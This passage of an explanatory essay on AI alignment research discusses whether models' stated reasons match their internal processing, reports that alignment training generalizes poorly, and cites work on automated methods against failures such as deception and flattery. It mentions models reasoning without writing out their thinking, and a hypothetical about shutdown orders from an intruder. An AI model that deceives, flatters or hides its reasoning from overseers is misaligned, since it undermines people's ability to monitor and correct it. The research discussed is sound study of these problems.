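A written reason also may not accurately describe what happened inside the model. In Kutasov and colleagues' training data, the reasons were explanations written for the reader, not the private reasoning that some models write before they answer. Even private reasoning may leave out more as models improve. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking.

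Lindsey, whose team studies the internal workings of Claude, also says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment came seven months after the same company published *Teaching Claude Why*. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI shares the worry and calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, because models increasingly work in situations unlike those in their training (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Alignment and distrust*).

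*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives evidence on the other side. AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in long audit conversations and on larger models. This is compatible with Lindsey, because a method can reduce deception on several tests and still leave the model's character unchanged in situations that no benchmark covers.

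Better evidence would come from cases in which a rule and its reason call for different actions. In all three of Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas, the right choice is not to do the harmful act, so a model that had only grown more cautious would score as well as one that understood why. Suppose instead that a model is taught to accept being shut down because the decision belongs to the people legitimately in charge, and then an intruder with a stolen password orders it to shut down. A model that learned only the rule would comply without telling anyone, while one that acts on the reason would alert the people in charge and let them decide.
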